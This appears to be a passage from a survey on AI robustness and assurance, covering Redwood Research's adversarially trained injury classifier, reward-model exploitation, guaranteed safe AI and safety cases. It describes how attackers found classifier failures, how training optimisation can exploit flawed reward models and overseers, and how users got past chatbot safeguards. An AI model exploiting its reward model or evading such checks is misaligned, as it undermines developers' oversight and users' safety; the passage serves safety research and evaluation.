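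After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, the researchers attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time.

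| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test excerpts | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless test excerpts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attack took, but the classifier did no better on ordinary excerpts. Its reliability there came mostly from a strict threshold. The researchers blocked anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, and people still liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. Many tasks would not allow such a strict filter.

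The test set contained about 100,000 excerpts, so two misses would correspond to about 2,000 in a hundred million. The test was also too small to show a modest improvement. Of the four classifiers Ziegler and colleagues compared, the best missed two injuries and the worst missed three.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) was more pessimistic than the paper. The organisation had hoped for a system with no detectable failures and concluded that it had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes, a researcher found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

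Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. The contractors tended to write borderline injuries, often with the same few tricks, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. A classifier could learn to flag those tricks without getting better at recognising injuries in general. If so, the doubled times apply only to a narrow set of attacks, and the premise that the tested situations cover the important ones is false.

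The trial offers even less evidence about objectives, because a classifier that does not understand a sentence may miss an injury even if training gave it the right goal. Redwood Research therefore proposed moving to tasks where only a competent system could cause a catastrophe, so that avoiding one would not require extra skill.

### Systems that train or judge other systems

Adversarial robustness also matters in the systems that developers use to align other AI systems. A common way to train a language model is to adjust it to get higher scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some bad answers, training will tend to find those answers, much as projected gradient descent finds adversarial examples, even if no one intends an attack.

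*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this argument to most alignment proposals of the time. Nearly all of them use helper systems to train or check the main one. FAR.AI judged the risk of exploitation high for reward models and for AI overseers whose verdicts serve as a training signal, but low to medium for auditing tools, since the main system gets no direct reward for fooling them. Some pressure to fool an audit remains if developers use it to decide which training run to keep.

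The argument also assumes that helpers will have exploitable errors. FAR.AI's best evidence comes from KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. An adversary trained with less than 14% as much computation beat it 97% of the time. Great skill evidently does not guarantee robustness, even in a program built to resist opponents. Go may be unrepresentative, but FAR.AI chose it because it expected such systems to be unusually hard to exploit.

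If training puts strong pressure on a helper model, such as a reward model, the method works only if the helper is robust. Robustness is not sufficient, however, because a helper whose scores cannot be inflated can still reward the wrong thing. For example, a reward model for CoinRun could measure perfectly whether the agent has reached the end of the level, but an agent trained with it would get no reward for the coin itself.

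Developers might also reduce the need for robust helpers. FAR.AI favoured work on fault-tolerant methods, which would align the main system even if its helpers had weaknesses, because it doubted that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Its subjective estimates were a 20% chance that researchers would solve it before that transformation, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would.

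### Proofs about an AI's effects on the world

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
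- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

A certificate for an image classifier needs no world model because it concerns only pixels and labels. A proof that a driving decision is safe must model the car and the people around it, because whether the decision injures someone depends on what they do next.

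This approach tries to limit a system's behaviour whatever its objective. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check its output instead of its network. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. If a verifier proves that both programs do the same thing and that the Rust version lacks certain security flaws, nobody needs to know why the model wrote it as it did.

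Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attacks are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

Even a flawless proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

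(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to estimate ε, and estimating it from past performance again requires assuming that deployment will resemble the past.

The specification can fail separately. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formally require a chatbot never to give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it when a capable AI optimises for it. A system can also meet its specification exactly and still be wrong, as the certified digit classifier was.

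### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. For example, engineers could verify that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He also argues that guaranteed safe AI does not solve the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time directly analysing what could go wrong.

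Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model need not be exact. It can overapproximate, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on this remains valid whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. Guarantees over short periods can be useful too if someone verifies the system again before each new period.

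This answers the demand for exactness well, but it does not settle whether a particular model allows for everything that could happen. If the temperature can reach 60, the proof fails, and no proof within the model can show this. A developer can widen the limits to be safer, but a model that allows almost anything supports few useful guarantees. Monitoring helps most when problems develop slowly enough for the backup to prevent harm.

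The objection about network size is strong against proofs about a whole language model but much weaker against proofs about the programs it writes, since a translated program can be far smaller than the model that wrote it. Hatfield-Dodds accepts this use of AI but denies that it replaces other safety work, because machine learning will outperform explicit software at many tasks and people will use it for them.

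Safeguarded AI, the main programme to grow out of these ideas, has since moved towards verifying what AI produces. The programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because it expected frontier models to gain the necessary abilities anyway.

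In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million to verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is focusing first on cybersecurity, where formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully.

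Other researchers still aim to certify language models' own behaviour. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. According to its abstract, these methods give stronger guarantees about untested cases than benchmarks or red teaming (having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses).

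### Safety cases

Developers can combine proofs, tests and other evidence in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British military definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In one kind of safety case, the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and their robustness becomes part of the evidence.

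*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who wants to show that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each member of the team, the developer plots the number of fulfilled requests against the time spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for other safeguards, such as banning accounts, and fits a smooth trend.

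This argument requires evidence that breaking a safeguard takes enough effort to keep the risk low, not that the safeguard is unbreakable. That requirement suits current technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that people and automated attacks can still consistently get past frontier models' safeguards, but that developers have greatly increased the effort required. It calls adversarial training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defence.

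Results also vary between developers and between kinds of misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, tested safeguards against widely available attacks in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Some systems resisted every family of attack tested, while others had many weaknesses. A safety case for one system or kind of misuse therefore cannot assume that results from another will carry over.

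The quality of the argument matters as well as the test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, the developer of Grok, a score of 10% for proof that its safeguards were sufficient. The company had written that it continually evaluates and improves robustness to attacks, but had not explained how, or why the results would be good enough. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among the gaps that regulation needs to address.

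Formal proofs can strengthen a safety case, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that their value depends partly on how closely the verified model matches the system in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that some doubt will remain even when much of a case is very well supported. If an argument needs three independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 86%.

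Evidence about how long attackers take is also of limited use outside human misuse. A person may give up after several hours, but training can easily test a reward model for weaknesses millions of times. If a defence doubled the time needed for each success, such a search would still have half as many successes in the same time.
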